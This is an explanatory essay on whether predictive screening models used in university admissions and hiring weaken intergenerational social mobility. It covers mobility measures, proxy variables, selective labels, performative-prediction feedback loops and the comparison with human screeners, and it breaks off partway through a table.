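# Can predictive models used in hiring and admissions reduce social mobility over generations?

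## What social mobility is and where screening models act on it

Social mobility is the movement of people between economic positions. Economists who study it across generations ask how closely adults' incomes follow their parents' incomes. Universities and employers affect this link when they choose among applicants, because a degree and a first job strongly influence later earnings. Some of them now use screening models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that score applicants. Developers usually build these models from records of earlier applicants, students or employees. Those records partly reflect parental background, meaning the income, education, occupation and connections of a person's parents. Researchers disagree about whether the models strengthen the link between parental background and children's incomes, weaken it or barely change it.

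Nina, an invented applicant, grows up in the United States with parents who earn half the average income. At seventeen she applies to a large public university, where a model may score her essay. Virginia Tech (2025), which received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, announced that it would pair its human essay readers with an AI-supported model developed by its own researchers. A model may also review her transcript. Colleges told Fortune (2025) that they use AI mainly to review transcripts and reduce data entry and do not rely on it for the decision itself, though an essay rating can still raise or lower an application's ranking. Four years later Nina applies for jobs, where screening by model is an older practice. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions offices as borrowing it from hiring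 managers. A model may therefore score her once or twice when she applies to university, and again for every job she applies for.

Those scores matter a great deal. *Equality of opportunity* (Kenworthy, 2025) reports that roughly 30% of Americans from the bottom fifth of family incomes reach the middle fifth or higher. The figure is 53% among those who finish a four-year degree, and it would be 60% if parents' income made no difference. The gap between 30% and 53% is large, but it overstates what a degree would do for a randomly chosen child, because some of it must come from who gets into college and finishes.

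### Measuring mobility

Social mobility can mean two different things. Absolute mobility compares children's living standards with their parents', usually as the share of children who earn more than their parents did, after inflation. In the United States that share fell from about 90% for people born in 1940 to about 50% for those born in the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Economic and Social Mobility* (2025), a review by a committee of experts. *The American Dream Is Not a Coin Flip*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, disputes the 50% figure because the study behind it also included estimates using other measures of income and prices, which stayed above 50%.

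Relative mobility concerns position: how strongly parents' place in the income distribution predicts their children's place. Fast growth can make nearly every child richer than their parents while leaving the order of families unchanged, and Deutscher and Mazumder (2023), in *Measuring Intergenerational Income Mobility*, found that a region can do well on absolute mobility and badly on relative mobility. Screening bears mostly on the relative kind. A university with 7,000 places fills 7,000 places whichever model ranks the applicants, so if Nina gets in, somebody else does not. (A model that matched people to places better might also raise total output, and with it absolute mobility, but that is a separate effect.)

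The standard measure of relative mobility is the intergenerational elasticity, or IGE. It is the slope ρ in the regression

log(child income) = constant + ρ · log(parent income) + error,

where both incomes are, ideally, averages over a whole working life. Because both sides are in logarithms, ρ is the percentage by which a child's expected income rises when parental income is 1% higher. At ρ = 0 parental income predicts nothing. At ρ = 1 children can expect to keep the whole of their parents' advantage or disadvantage.

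Suppose ρ = 0.4 and a child's parents earn twice the average. The child's expected income is then 2^0.4 times the average, or about 32% above it. If the same slope applies to the next generation, and grandparents matter only through parents, the grandchild's expected income is 2^0.16 times the average, or about 12% above it. Nina's parents earn half the average, so her expected income is about 24% below average and her children's is about 10% below. "Average" here means the geometric mean, which is based on log incomes and is lower than the ordinary mean. Because the error term is large, many children's incomes will be far from these expected values.

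The main alternative is the rank-rank slope. Researchers rank parents from 1 to 100 by income, rank children the same way, and measure how much a child's expected rank rises for each one-place rise in the parents' rank. In the United States, the slope is about 0.34. If Nina's parents are at the 20th percentile, 30 places below the middle, her expected rank is about 10 places below the middle, at the 40th percentile.

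The measures can disagree because the IGE equals the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes multiplied by the ratio of the children's income spread to the parents'. If inequality grows between the generations, the IGE rises even when nobody changes rank. Growing inequality alone does not affect rank measures, which can also include people with zero income, whose log income is undefined. Boustan, Jensen and colleagues (2025) give both reasons for preferring ranks in *Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in 15 Destination Countries*. Persistence, the degree to which income position passes from parents to children, can mean either measure.

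### How persistent income is

The table compares the measures for four countries. The IGEs compare fathers with sons and come from *Social Mobility in Western Countries* (Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes, 2026), which took them from the team behind the World Bank's *Global Database on Intergenerational Mobility*. The rank-rank slopes come from *Intergenerational Income Mobility in France* (Kenedi and Sirugue, 2023), which estimated the slope for France and collected the rest from other studies.

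| Country | IGE | Rank-rank slope |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.54 | 0.341 |
| Italy | 0.49 | 0.300 |
| France | 0.36 | 0.303 |
| Sweden | 0.27 | 0.197 |

The United States is the least mobile of the four countries on both measures, and Sweden is the most mobile. Italy looks much less mobile than France by the IGE but equally mobile by rank.

The ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimated levels, which vary a lot with the method. Almost no dataset contains lifetime incomes for two generations, so researchers fill the gap in different ways, with errors in opposite directions. Averaging parents' income over only a few years lowers the IGE because good and bad years add noise. Incomes at 28 also understate the gaps that will open by 45, because people who earn most over a lifetime tend to have incomes that rise faster. Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Identification and Estimation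 of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures*, applied three methods to one American survey, for people born between 1954 and 1977. Three-year averages in mid-career gave an IGE of 0.43. A method that predicts children's income paths over their careers gave 0.50, and the paper's own estimator, which uses machine learning to fill in the unobserved years for both generations, gave 0.64. For a child whose parents earn twice the average, an IGE of 0.43 implies an expected income 35% above average, while 0.64 implies one 56% above.

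When parents' incomes are missing, researchers predict them from information such as education and occupation. Predicted incomes vary less than real ones, and because the variance of parental income is the denominator of the IGE, the estimate comes out too high. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) notes this bias in some American studies. The IGEs in the table also rely on predicted incomes. Kenedi and Sirugue, who had the same problem in France, checked their method on American data that include parents' actual incomes. The check lowered their French IGE from 0.527 to 0.396 but raised the rank-rank slope only from 0.303 to 0.314. This is a good reason to use ranks when testing whether a policy or technology has modestly changed mobility.

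It is unsettled whether relative mobility has been falling in the United States. Most of the studies that Kenworthy lists find no change since the 1970s, and a few find a decline. Opportunity Insights' *National Trends*, a summary of research by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues on 57 million children, reports that earnings gaps by parental income grew by 30% among white Americans born between 1978 and 1992, while the gap between Black and white children from low-income families shrank by 30%. These changes occurred among people most of whom entered university before the current admissions tools existed, so anyone who attributes a later shift to screening models will have to separate their effect from trends like these.

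### Why income persists

The usual starting point is a theory that the economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes published in 1979 and extended in 1986. In it, parents divide their income between their own consumption and their children. What they spend on a child builds human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a person productive, and employers later pay for it. A poor family with a gifted child would gain by borrowing against the child's future earnings, but lenders do not offer such loans, so the child gets the education that the parents can afford. In the version that Nybom and colleagues set out, every family invests the same fraction of its income, so rich families invest more money and their children earn more. If that were the only channel, the IGE would equal α, the percentage by which human capital rises when investment rises by 1%.

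Nybom and colleagues then add more channels, including one that matters a great deal for screening. They let a child's income depend on the parents' relative income even at equal productivity, with a strength they call γ. Employers might reward parental background because they cannot observe productivity well and treat a prosperous family as a favourable sign, which is a form of statistical discrimination (judging a person partly by the average of a group). Well-connected parents might also use their contacts to help their children. Becker and Tomes had already listed "family reputation and connection" among the things that raise a child's income. If the model leaves out inherited talent and parents' own education, the IGE is the sum of α, γ and a term for the better neighbourhoods and classmates that richer parents can buy.

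Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.25, the neighbourhood term is 0.05 and γ is 0.10, for an IGE of 0.40. An employer's screening model that measured productivity perfectly and ignored everything else would remove γ and lower the IGE to 0.30. The remaining 0.30 would persist because, by the time Nina applies, her skills already reflect what her parents could spend. A model that rewarded signs of family wealth would raise γ. Real selection is more complicated, partly because university admission adds to human capital as well as recognising it. But most of the disagreement about screening models involves the distinction between productivity that parents paid for and rewards that come from having those parents, regardless of productivity.

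### How a screening model works

A screening model's inputs are information about each applicant, such as grades, test results, words in an essay or CV, and schools attended. The label is the past outcome that developers train the model to predict, such as admission, hiring, university grades or a performance rating. Training is a search for the mathematical function of the inputs that best reproduces the labels in past records. That function gives each new applicant a score, which can often be read as a probability ("a 62% chance of finishing the degree"). Applicants who score above a cut-off get the place, the interview or a human reader's attention. The number of places usually determines the cut-off.

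In *Who Gets Ahead?*, the economist Sander de Vries (2026) built a research model that has inputs, a label and a score, but no cut-off, because nobody uses it to select applicants. The inputs are 91 facts about the families of 1.7 million Dutch children, the label is the child's income rank in adulthood, and the score is the expected rank. A screening model would rarely include such family facts openly, and its label is usually much closer to the decision than adult income is.

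The meaning of a high score depends on the outcome the model is trained to predict, called the label. If the label is past admission, the model learns to reproduce the decisions of earlier admissions officers, including whatever preferences they had. If it is first-year grades, the model's scores can differ from those decisions, although grades also depend on whether a student has to work nights to pay the rent. A performance rating depends partly on the judgement of the manager who gave it.

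A cut-off can also require more ability from disadvantaged applicants, even when the scores are accurate. Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, describe a society in which each person has an ability between 0 and 1. A disadvantaged person who gets an opportunity succeeds with probability σ times ability, and an advantaged person with that probability plus a bonus τ. If, to keep the arithmetic simple, we set σ at 0.8, τ at 0.2 and the cut-off at a 60% chance of success, an advantaged applicant needs an ability of 0.5 to get in and a disadvantaged one needs 0.75. The thresholds differ because success depends partly on parents, and accurate scores reflect that.

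Leaving parental income out of a model's inputs does not stop it from affecting the scores, because other inputs can be proxies that carry information about parental background. Kenworthy reports that American children from low-income families are increasingly less likely than richer children to take part in clubs, bands and sports teams. Suppose past students who listed four years of rowing tended to get good grades, through some mix of discipline and well-funded schooling. A model trained on those grades will give weight to rowing, so Nina, whose school has no boats, will lose points even though nobody meant to penalize her for her parents' income. Proxies are usually also real signs of ability, so deleting all of them tends to make the model less accurate.

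Selective labels are a gap in the training data that arises because outcomes exist only for people who were selected. A university knows the grades of the students it admitted but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose it rejected 970 of the last 1,000 applicants from schools like Nina's and admitted the other 30 because their teachers wrote exceptional letters that never entered the database. The records then hold grades for only those 30, so a model trained on them may overestimate how well the typical applicant from such a school would do. If instead the 30 struggled because they lacked money, the model may underestimate applicants who would have a scholarship. Either way, the university cannot easily find out, because it has no grades for the applicants it rejected. Once the model's own rejections determine which grades the next version trains on, they create a feedback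 loop, a kind of process that researchers in performative prediction study formally.

### Four positions

Between a screening model and social mobility lies a chain: parental background shapes the inputs, the inputs produce a score, the score affects who gets in, getting in affects income, and income affects the next generation's start. No published study appears to have measured the whole of it for any model. Time is the main obstacle. Someone who entered university in 2026 at the age of eighteen will reach the age at which income ranks settle down, the early thirties, around 2040, and that person's children a generation later. The evidence is therefore about single links, and much of the dispute concerns which link matters most. There are four main positions:

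- Models trained on past outcomes entrench parental background, because their labels record inherited advantages and their inputs are full of proxies for them.
- Models widen access, because the people who would otherwise do the screening lean on parental background even more.
- More accurate screening lowers mobility even when it is unbiased, because much of what it measures better is skill that richer parents paid to develop.
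- Screening models make little difference, because most persistence arises before anybody applies or through channels that selection does not touch.

The entrenchment and access positions disagree partly over something that can be tested by giving the same applications to models and to people and seeing whose choices follow parental background more closely. The claim that models make little difference depends on how much of the persistence across generations passes through selection. *Social Connections and the Persistence of Income Across Generations* (Laliberté and Whalley, 2026) finds that differences in which employers people work for account for close to a third of the Canadian rank-rank slope. This is only a hint of how much selection matters, because selection by employers is just one reason for those differences.

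Another question is whether the effects grow over generations. In the worked example, an advantage of 32% shrank to 12% after one more generation, but that assumed a fixed slope, and a model that retrains on its own decisions might change the slope. The last question is whether a different objective would help. A university could select the students who would benefit most from a place, instead of those likely to do best anyway, or it could count the effect on later generations, as the society in Heidari and Kleinberg's model does. Someone who thinks accurate screening lowers mobility could accept all the other camps' measurements and still blame the objective that universities and employers choose for the models.

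## The case that models trained on past outcomes entrench parental background

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article, is the best-known statement of this position. It argues that flawed data allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", that data can also reflect biases widespread in society, and that some of the useful patterns data mining finds are simply old patterns of exclusion. The article is about discrimination law, but its argument applies almost unchanged to parental background.

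Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, makes a sociological version of this argument about hiring. The title adapts "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for how people with limited information and attention rely on rules of thumb. Xiao argues that hiring models are similarly limited because they can use only what engineers can turn into numbers, and their training data come from an unequal past. In Xiao's account, the models give weight to elite degrees and good connections because these predict the label they are trained to predict, and employers then mistake the score for a neutral measure of merit. Xiao calls the result "computational inevitability". The paper is theoretical and has no new data, and "inevitability" is too strong because an employer can change the label or the inputs.

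The case is strongest when its mechanisms work together. Past favouritism biases the outcomes used to train the model, and proxies for parental background allow the model to reproduce that bias. Rejecting applicants then removes the data that would have exposed the mistake, and those applicants may end up doing as poorly as the model predicted. Each of these problems has a remedy when it occurs alone, but the later ones tend to stop the remedies for the earlier ones from working.

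### Labels that record past favour

Suppose a law firm trains a model on which of its past associates became partners. If the existing partners promoted people partly for their manners and family contacts, the promotion outcome reflects both good work and favouritism, and the two can't be separated using that outcome alone. A larger dataset of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the biased promotion rate.

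There is good evidence of such a pattern in one profession, academia. Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026), in *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, compared American academics with doctorates in the same field from the same institution. Those whose parents had no college degree were 10% less likely to have tenure at a top research university than classmates with a parent who held a graduate degree other than a PhD, and they earned 3% less. A model trained on such records to predict tenure would give the first group lower scores if its inputs partly reflected parental education.

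The study covers the link between parental background and the label in a single occupation, and it involved no screening model. Some of the gap could come from work that parents' money and advice made easier, which is closer to the human-capital channel in Becker and Tomes's theory than to favouritism based on family background. A model trained on tenure would reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

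Small gaps in average scores also matter more when places are scarce. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that admits the top 5% of the higher group then admits about 3.3% of the lower one, which is about a third fewer people than a 5% admission rate would give.

### Proxies, and how much background can predict

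In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) discusses proxies under the name "redundant encodings" and sees no obvious way to decide how much correlation with a forbidden characteristic is too much.

A robustness check in de Vries's Dutch study shows how well some inputs can stand in for others, though the check did not concern screening. Among 1.1 million children whose parents' education was on record, the prediction model explained 17.7% of the variation in adult income rank. When de Vries removed every variable about the education of parents and extended family and retrained the model, it explained 17.6%. The remaining variables, including income, wealth and occupation, already contained nearly all the predictive information that education could add.

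In the same study, when de Vries ranked children by parental income alone, the top 0.5% had an average income rank of 73 as adults and the bottom 0.5% had an average of 31. Ranking the children by all 91 family characteristics widened the gap from 42 ranks to 61, with averages of 78 and 17. In this second ranking, 64% of the top group reached the top fifth of incomes, compared with fewer than 1% of the bottom group. Across the whole population, the 91 characteristics explained 17.2% of the variation in income rank, about 55% more than parental income did. They also explained 26.1% of the variation in children's own education, which matters because universities and employers often train models on educational outcomes.

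These figures measure what a model could learn from family records, which employers and universities do not hold. De Vries used government files on parents' wealth, health costs and encounters with the police, and on the incomes of aunts and uncles. A screening model has to infer family background from a CV or a transcript, and will recover less of it. Xiao suggests elite credentials and professional networks as proxies for family background. Xiao also cites a study in which large language models gave 72% of the roles they generated to graduates of top institutions, compared with under 9% in real data. This suggests that such models strongly associate jobs with prestigious universities, although generating a fictional career is a different task from scoring a real applicant.

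Two of de Vries's other results suggest that privilege doesn't explain all of the 61-rank gap. The recorded family characteristics leave more than four fifths of the variation in income unexplained, so even the full model would be wrong about most individuals by a wide margin. And children adopted from abroad did gain from growing up in a more advantaged family, but by 70% less than the pattern among birth children would imply. Much of what family records predict therefore seems to be in place at birth. A model that picked up background through proxies would pick up a mixture of privilege and traits that an employer would reasonably call ability.

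### Selective labels and feedback loops

Employers see outcomes only for the people they hire, a problem known as selective labels. If a model scores an applicant too low and the employer rejects them, there is no record of how they would have performed, so the error can't be corrected when the model is retrained. An applicant scored too high may be hired and perform poorly, which does provide data for correcting the model. Over time, retraining therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

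*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five feedback loops, including this one. It described a decision system as a chain that runs from the population to a person's real qualities, the recorded version of those qualities, the outcome and the trained model. A loop arises when a decision affects one of those links. The university example in the first row below and the hiring example in the fourth come from the paper. The other rows adapt its cases from lending and online recommendations.

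| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in admissions or hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | Pupils at a school with few successful applicants stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real qualities | A rejected applicant misses a year of training and ends up less skilled |
| Feature | The record of those qualities | The same applicant's CV shows a gap, whatever they learned in the meantime |
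| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees the performance only of people it hired |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A manager gives a low-scoring recruit dull work, and the recruit's rating suffers |

The second and third rows both describe a rejected applicant who gains no experience and then looks weaker. In the feature loop, the applicant is as capable as before, so a lower score the next year is a mistake. In the individual loop, the applicant really has fallen behind, so the lower score is accurate and an auditor who compared scores with skills would find nothing wrong with it.

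Pagan and colleagues add a variant in which people change their own data in response to the model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success uses the number of books in the home. Rich families can usually respond to a known model more easily than poor ones, because books, tutors and unpaid internships cost money.

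Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling feedback loops, in which decisions bring about the predicted outcome, from self-negating ones, in which decisions prevent it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses records from Germany's Federal Employment Agency to study a self-negating case, in which jobseekers with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed get training that helps them find work. By contrast, according to Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the algorithm used by Austria's employment service gave women, older people and disabled people lower scores for employment potential, which reduced their access to support.

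Whether a low score entrenches disadvantage therefore depends on how the institution uses it. Selective admission and hiring are closer to the Austrian case, because applicants with low scores don't get the place or the job.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the mathematics for predictions that change outcomes. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In ordinary machine learning the data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so D(θ) stands for the applicants and outcomes that appear once an institution deploys the model with parameters θ. Each data point Z consists of a person's inputs and outcome, and a loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that person. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

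PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the data distribution, so adjusting them can lower the expected loss either by predicting people's outcomes more accurately or by changing people so that their outcomes are easier to predict.

Institutions rarely know D(θ) for models they have not tried. Instead, they retrain by deploying a model, collecting the new data, fitting the best model to those data, and deploying that. The model at round t+1, θₜ₊₁, minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues call this process repeated risk minimisation. It may settle at a stable point, a model that best fits the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. This generally differs from an optimal point, a model with the lowest performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anybody can verify a stable point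 by retraining once, but verifying an optimal point requires knowing how every alternative model would do on the data it would produce, so an employer would have to know what would have happened under hiring policies it never used.

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is that retraining converges quickly to a single stable point if ε is less than m/L. Here ε is the most that the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit, m measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and L measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The distance from the stable point to any optimal point is at most a constant times ε. If ε is larger than m/L, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the model's forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

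"Performative Prediction" includes a toy model of a biased coin, which can be applied to parental background by letting the two sides be applicants from richer and poorer families. A rich applicant succeeds with probability ½ + μ + εθ and a poor one with probability ½ − μ − εθ. Here μ sets the gap that exists without any model, θ is how far the model's scores for the two groups lie from 50%, and ε is the strength of the feedback from scores to outcomes. If μ is 0.10 and ε is 0.3, 60% of rich applicants and 40% of poor ones would succeed without feedback. Retraining leads to the stable point θ = μ/(1 − ε), about 0.143, where the success rates are 64.3% and 35.7%. Feedback has widened the gap from 20 points to nearly 29.

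The optimal point is worse for the poor group than the stable point. It lies at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25, and gives success rates of 32.5% for the poor group and 67.5% for the other. It is optimal only in that it minimizes prediction error. Outcomes are easier to predict when success rates are near 0 or 1 than when they are near one half, so the most accurate model pushes the groups further apart. The example also partly supports critics of the entrenchment position, because both points are zero if μ is zero. In this model, feedback enlarges an existing difference but cannot sustain one that started as a mistake.

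### Why a calibration check can pass a self-fulfilling model

Calibration is a standard test of a model that produces probabilities. Of the applicants given a 60% chance of success, about 60% should succeed. A stricter version, multicalibration, requires this within each of many groups, such as first-generation students at rural schools. It seems like the right safeguard against a model that underestimates poor applicants.

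Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, examined how useful the test is when predictions influence outcomes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public reacts to them. In 1954 Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there are forecasts that account for this reaction and still come true on average. Perdomo showed that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently using multicalibration, no matter how abruptly outcomes respond, but he also proved that these forecasts can be useless.

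The proof's invented world is like a college whose students are all alike on paper. The college forecasts each student's chance of graduating. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance turns out to be one percentage point higher, and if it is above 50%, one point lower, so every forecast is wrong. But suppose the college gives half the students a forecast of exactly 50% and the other half 50.001%. The first half graduate at a rate of 51% and the second at about 49%, so the errors cancel. The forecasts will pass any accuracy test that treats 50% and 50.001% as practically the same.

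Those predictions explain none of the variation in who graduates. Their average squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting a 50% chance of heads on each flip of a fair coin. If the college had forecast 100% for everybody, 99% would have graduated and the error would have been 0.01. If it had forecast 0%, 1% would have graduated and the error would also have been 0.01. Prediction error is therefore the same for a college where nearly everyone graduates as for one where nearly nobody does. The same construction can be repeated separately for every kind of student, so that the predictions match the graduation rate in every group but explain none of the variation within any group.

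A second theorem in the paper explains why models pass this check so easily. When outcomes are yes-or-no, as graduation is, a multicalibrated model is also performatively stable against the models in the comparison, meaning that none of them does better on the data that its use has produced. Suppose a university's model gives students from Nina's school a 40% chance of finishing, advisers spend their time on students with better odds, and 40% of Nina's schoolmates finish. The auditor compares the forecast with the outcome and finds a match. To see the problem, the auditor would need data from D(θ) for some other θ, where the same students had received a different score or the advisers had not seen it.

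The opposite happens in the German case, where the model's forecasts become less reliable as the agency trains more jobseekers. If models are judged only by accuracy, one that helps people can look worse than one that holds them back.

Perdomo's result is an existence proof, and his example is extreme because the forecast almost entirely determines the outcome. The result doesn't show how much a score changes outcomes in real admissions. If the effect is small, calibration is still informative about the people the institution selected.

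### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose an employer hires trainees from two groups. Parents in group A have degrees and parents in group B do not. The model has no data on parents' education, but it does have the applicants' schools, which in this example identify their group. It predicts each applicant's chance of earning a good rating in the first year. The groups are equally able, and with equal treatment 60% of each would earn a good rating. The first version of the model gives group A the correct score of 60% but gives group B 40%, perhaps because an early training label was biased.

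Managers see the scores and give better work to trainees with higher ones. Suppose the share of a group who earn a good rating is 0.4 times 60%, the share under equal treatment, plus 0.6 times the group's score. Each year the employer retrains the model, and a group's new score is its latest success rate. This is a simple case of the rule studied in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Group A's score stays at 60%. The table gives group B's score under four sets of assumptions.

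| | Everyone hired, fair ratings | Everyone hired, group B rated unfairly | Cut-off at 50% | Cut-off at 50%, 4 points lost for each year out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Round 1 | 48% | 44% | 40% | 36% |
| Round 2 | 52.8% | 46.4% | 40% | 32% |
| Round 3 | 55.7% | 47.8% | 40% | 28% |

In the first column, the mistake fades by itself as the gap between the groups shrinks by two fifths each round and group B's score approaches 60%. Hardt proved that if outcomes contain any component that does not depend on the model (a "stable signal"), retraining converges towards that signal as long as the feedback coefficient (0.6 here) is below 1. With stronger feedback, convergence requires an extra penalty on large scores or a rescaling after each round. In Hardt's example, clicks on a website depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining still ends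 up ranking by quality. This is the best theoretical argument against the entrenchment position. Some models that run over generations also support it, including *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), in which gaps between groups open by chance and close again.

The second column shows a case the argument leaves out, in which managers mark down group B's equally good work, so that only 50% would earn a good rating even with equal treatment. That prejudice does not depend on the model either, so it is part of the stable signal, and retraining leads to 50%. Retraining therefore corrects the error the model introduced but not the one in the label.

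The third column adds a hiring cut-off of 50%. Nobody in group B reaches it, so the employer hires none of them, receives no new ratings for the group and has no reason to change the group's score. Hardt's proof assumes that every kind of applicant remains in the data, however rare, and a strict cut-off violates this assumption. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply either, because a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can switch an applicant from rejected to hired.

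In the last column, the same people reapply each year, and the model deducts four points for every year without relevant work. Group B's score falls to 28%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 32.

Several changes would break the loop. In the third column, the employer could hire some of group B below the cut-off. One round would not be enough, because managers would still see a score of 40% and only 48% of those hired would earn good ratings. A second round would bring the score to 52.8%, after which the group would qualify without help. If the employer hid the scores from managers, a single round would reveal the group's true rate of 60%.

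The employer could also calculate the final score, using another of Hardt's results. While the scores are still moving, the ratio of one change to the previous one measures the strength of the feedback. In the first column the changes are 8 points and then 4.8, a ratio of 0.6. From this the employer could work out the final score of 60% and adopt it at once. In the third column the scores never move, so there is no ratio to compute.

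The fourth column shows the difficult case. If the lost years have affected only the CV, a trial with hidden scores would still show that 60% of group B succeed with equal treatment. If the lost years have reduced actual skill at the same rate, only 48% would now succeed, and the trial would confirm that they belong below the cut-off. Although the two groups began equal, the model's low predictions for group B would be largely correct by the third year.

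All four columns leave out other employers. In practice, a rejected applicant can often gain experience elsewhere, which would break the loop. This is harder when many employers buy their screening from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines applications screened this way and reports that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce.

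## The case that models widen access compared with human screeners

An employer that drops its screening model goes back to recruiters who skim CVs, employees who recommend people they know, and interviewers who decide whether a candidate seems polished. All of these can favour applicants with well-placed parents. Defenders of screening models therefore say that a biased model may still let in more applicants without that advantage than the methods it replaces, whereas the entrenchment argument tends to compare the model with a fair process.

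### How people judge background

The sociologist Lauren Rivera spent nine months observing recruitment events and hiring meetings, and interviewing staff, at banks and at large law and consulting firms. Her research suggests that such jobs go disproportionately to upper-class candidates from prestigious universities, according to NYU Law, which hosted a discussion of her 2015 book *Pedigree*. Rivera argued at the event that more standardised interviews could make hiring more meritocratic, and standardisation is also part of the case for using models.

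An experiment can separate the effects of background and ability, which watching meetings cannot. Rivera and Tilcsik sent applications from invented law students to 316 offices of large American law firms in fourteen cities. The CVs were identical except for randomly assigned signals of gender and of a privileged or modest background. Men with the privileged signals received significantly more callbacks than each of the other three groups. All the students attended selective but non-elite law schools, so school prestige cannot explain the difference.

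The USC Schaeffer Center describes a larger experiment in which a researcher sent 2,096 applications to 1,048 job openings, two to each employer, a day apart. One application mentioned a classical music club and a tennis league, and the other a country music club and a bowling league. Mentioning classical music and tennis raised the chance of a callback for women applying to customer-facing jobs. In the law firm experiment the advantage went to men, so the effect of these cues seems to vary with the job and the applicant. Neither experiment gives a general figure for how much human screeners favour a privileged background.

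In interviews, speech is another cue. Quartz's *Yale study shows class bias creeps into the hiring process* reports on five studies, four of which tested how accurately people perceive social class from a few seconds of speech. The researchers concluded that these snap perceptions skew hiring managers' views of a candidate's competence, fit and appropriate pay. Online profiles may have a similar effect. A German experiment described by the University of Copenhagen (2025) varied the hobbies on applicants' social media between highbrow and lowbrow. Aarhus University summarises the findings as evidence that such details can shape perceptions of applicants.

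### How referrals pass jobs down

Many firms consider people whom their own employees recommend before they look at strangers. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) models the effects of this practice across generations. In the model, each firm has one worker about to retire, who recommends one young person. People mostly recommend others like themselves, whether in ethnicity, gender or income (homophily). The firm learns how productive the recommended person would be and hires them only if they would be worth more than the average recruit from the pool of open applications. That pool contains everyone nobody recommended and everyone a firm has already turned down.

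In this invented example, talent has the same distribution in two groups, so any gap between them comes from who knows whom. There are 200 young people and 100 jobs. Half of the young people belong to a well-connected group, and half of each group are productive. The well-connected group held 70 of the 100 jobs in the retiring generation. Each retiring worker recommends one person from their own group, and nobody receives two recommendations. Firms therefore see 70 well-connected candidates and 30 others, and hire the productive half of each, 35 and 15. The other 50 jobs go to people drawn at random from the 150 still looking, of whom 65 are well connected and 85 are not. That adds about 22 and 28. The well-connected group ends up with about 57 jobs and the other group with 43, although the two are equally able.

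The pool is also less attractive to employers because it includes people whom a firm has already seen and rejected. Of its 150 members, 100 never had a recommendation, and half of those are productive. The other 50 were rejected, and none of them is productive. A firm hiring from the pool therefore has a one-in-three chance of getting a productive worker, compared with one in two if it hired only from those who never had a recommendation. Bolte and colleagues call this a lemons effect and show that a hiring platform could remove it by identifying the applicants who have not yet had a chance. In the example, the 50 remaining jobs would then go to 15 well-connected people and 35 others. Each group would get 50 jobs in total, and the number of productive hires would rise from about 67 to 75.

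This is good theoretical support for the access position, because equality and productivity rise together. But the algorithm succeeds by taking into account whether an applicant has already had an opportunity through a referral, and few screening models have that information. Bolte and colleagues warn that an algorithm that scores open applications without taking networks into account may still be biased. The algorithm in the example is also used late, after firms have filled half the jobs.

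The gap in the example would close without help, falling from 40 jobs to about 13 and then to about 4. Bolte and colleagues note that inequality may not last without a poverty trap, in which people with poor prospects invest less in themselves. The model does not show how much parents' connections add to earnings in practice.

### How a model can improve on biased data

Cowgill (2020) explains in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* how a model trained on biased hiring decisions can be less biased than the people who made them, provided those people were inconsistent.

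Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a conventional and an unconventional candidate for one interview slot. The conventional candidate has a 30% chance of passing the interview and the unconventional one has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers the conventional type, but sometimes picks the other because of mood or the weather. The firm records only whether each applicant received an offer, so applicants who were never interviewed look the same as those who failed. A model trained on these records estimates each type's chance of being interviewed multiplied by its chance of passing, and always picks the type with the higher estimate.

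| How often recruiters pick the unconventional candidate | Offer rate in the data, unconventional | Offer rate in the data, conventional | Interviews passed, recruiters choosing | Interviews passed, model choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
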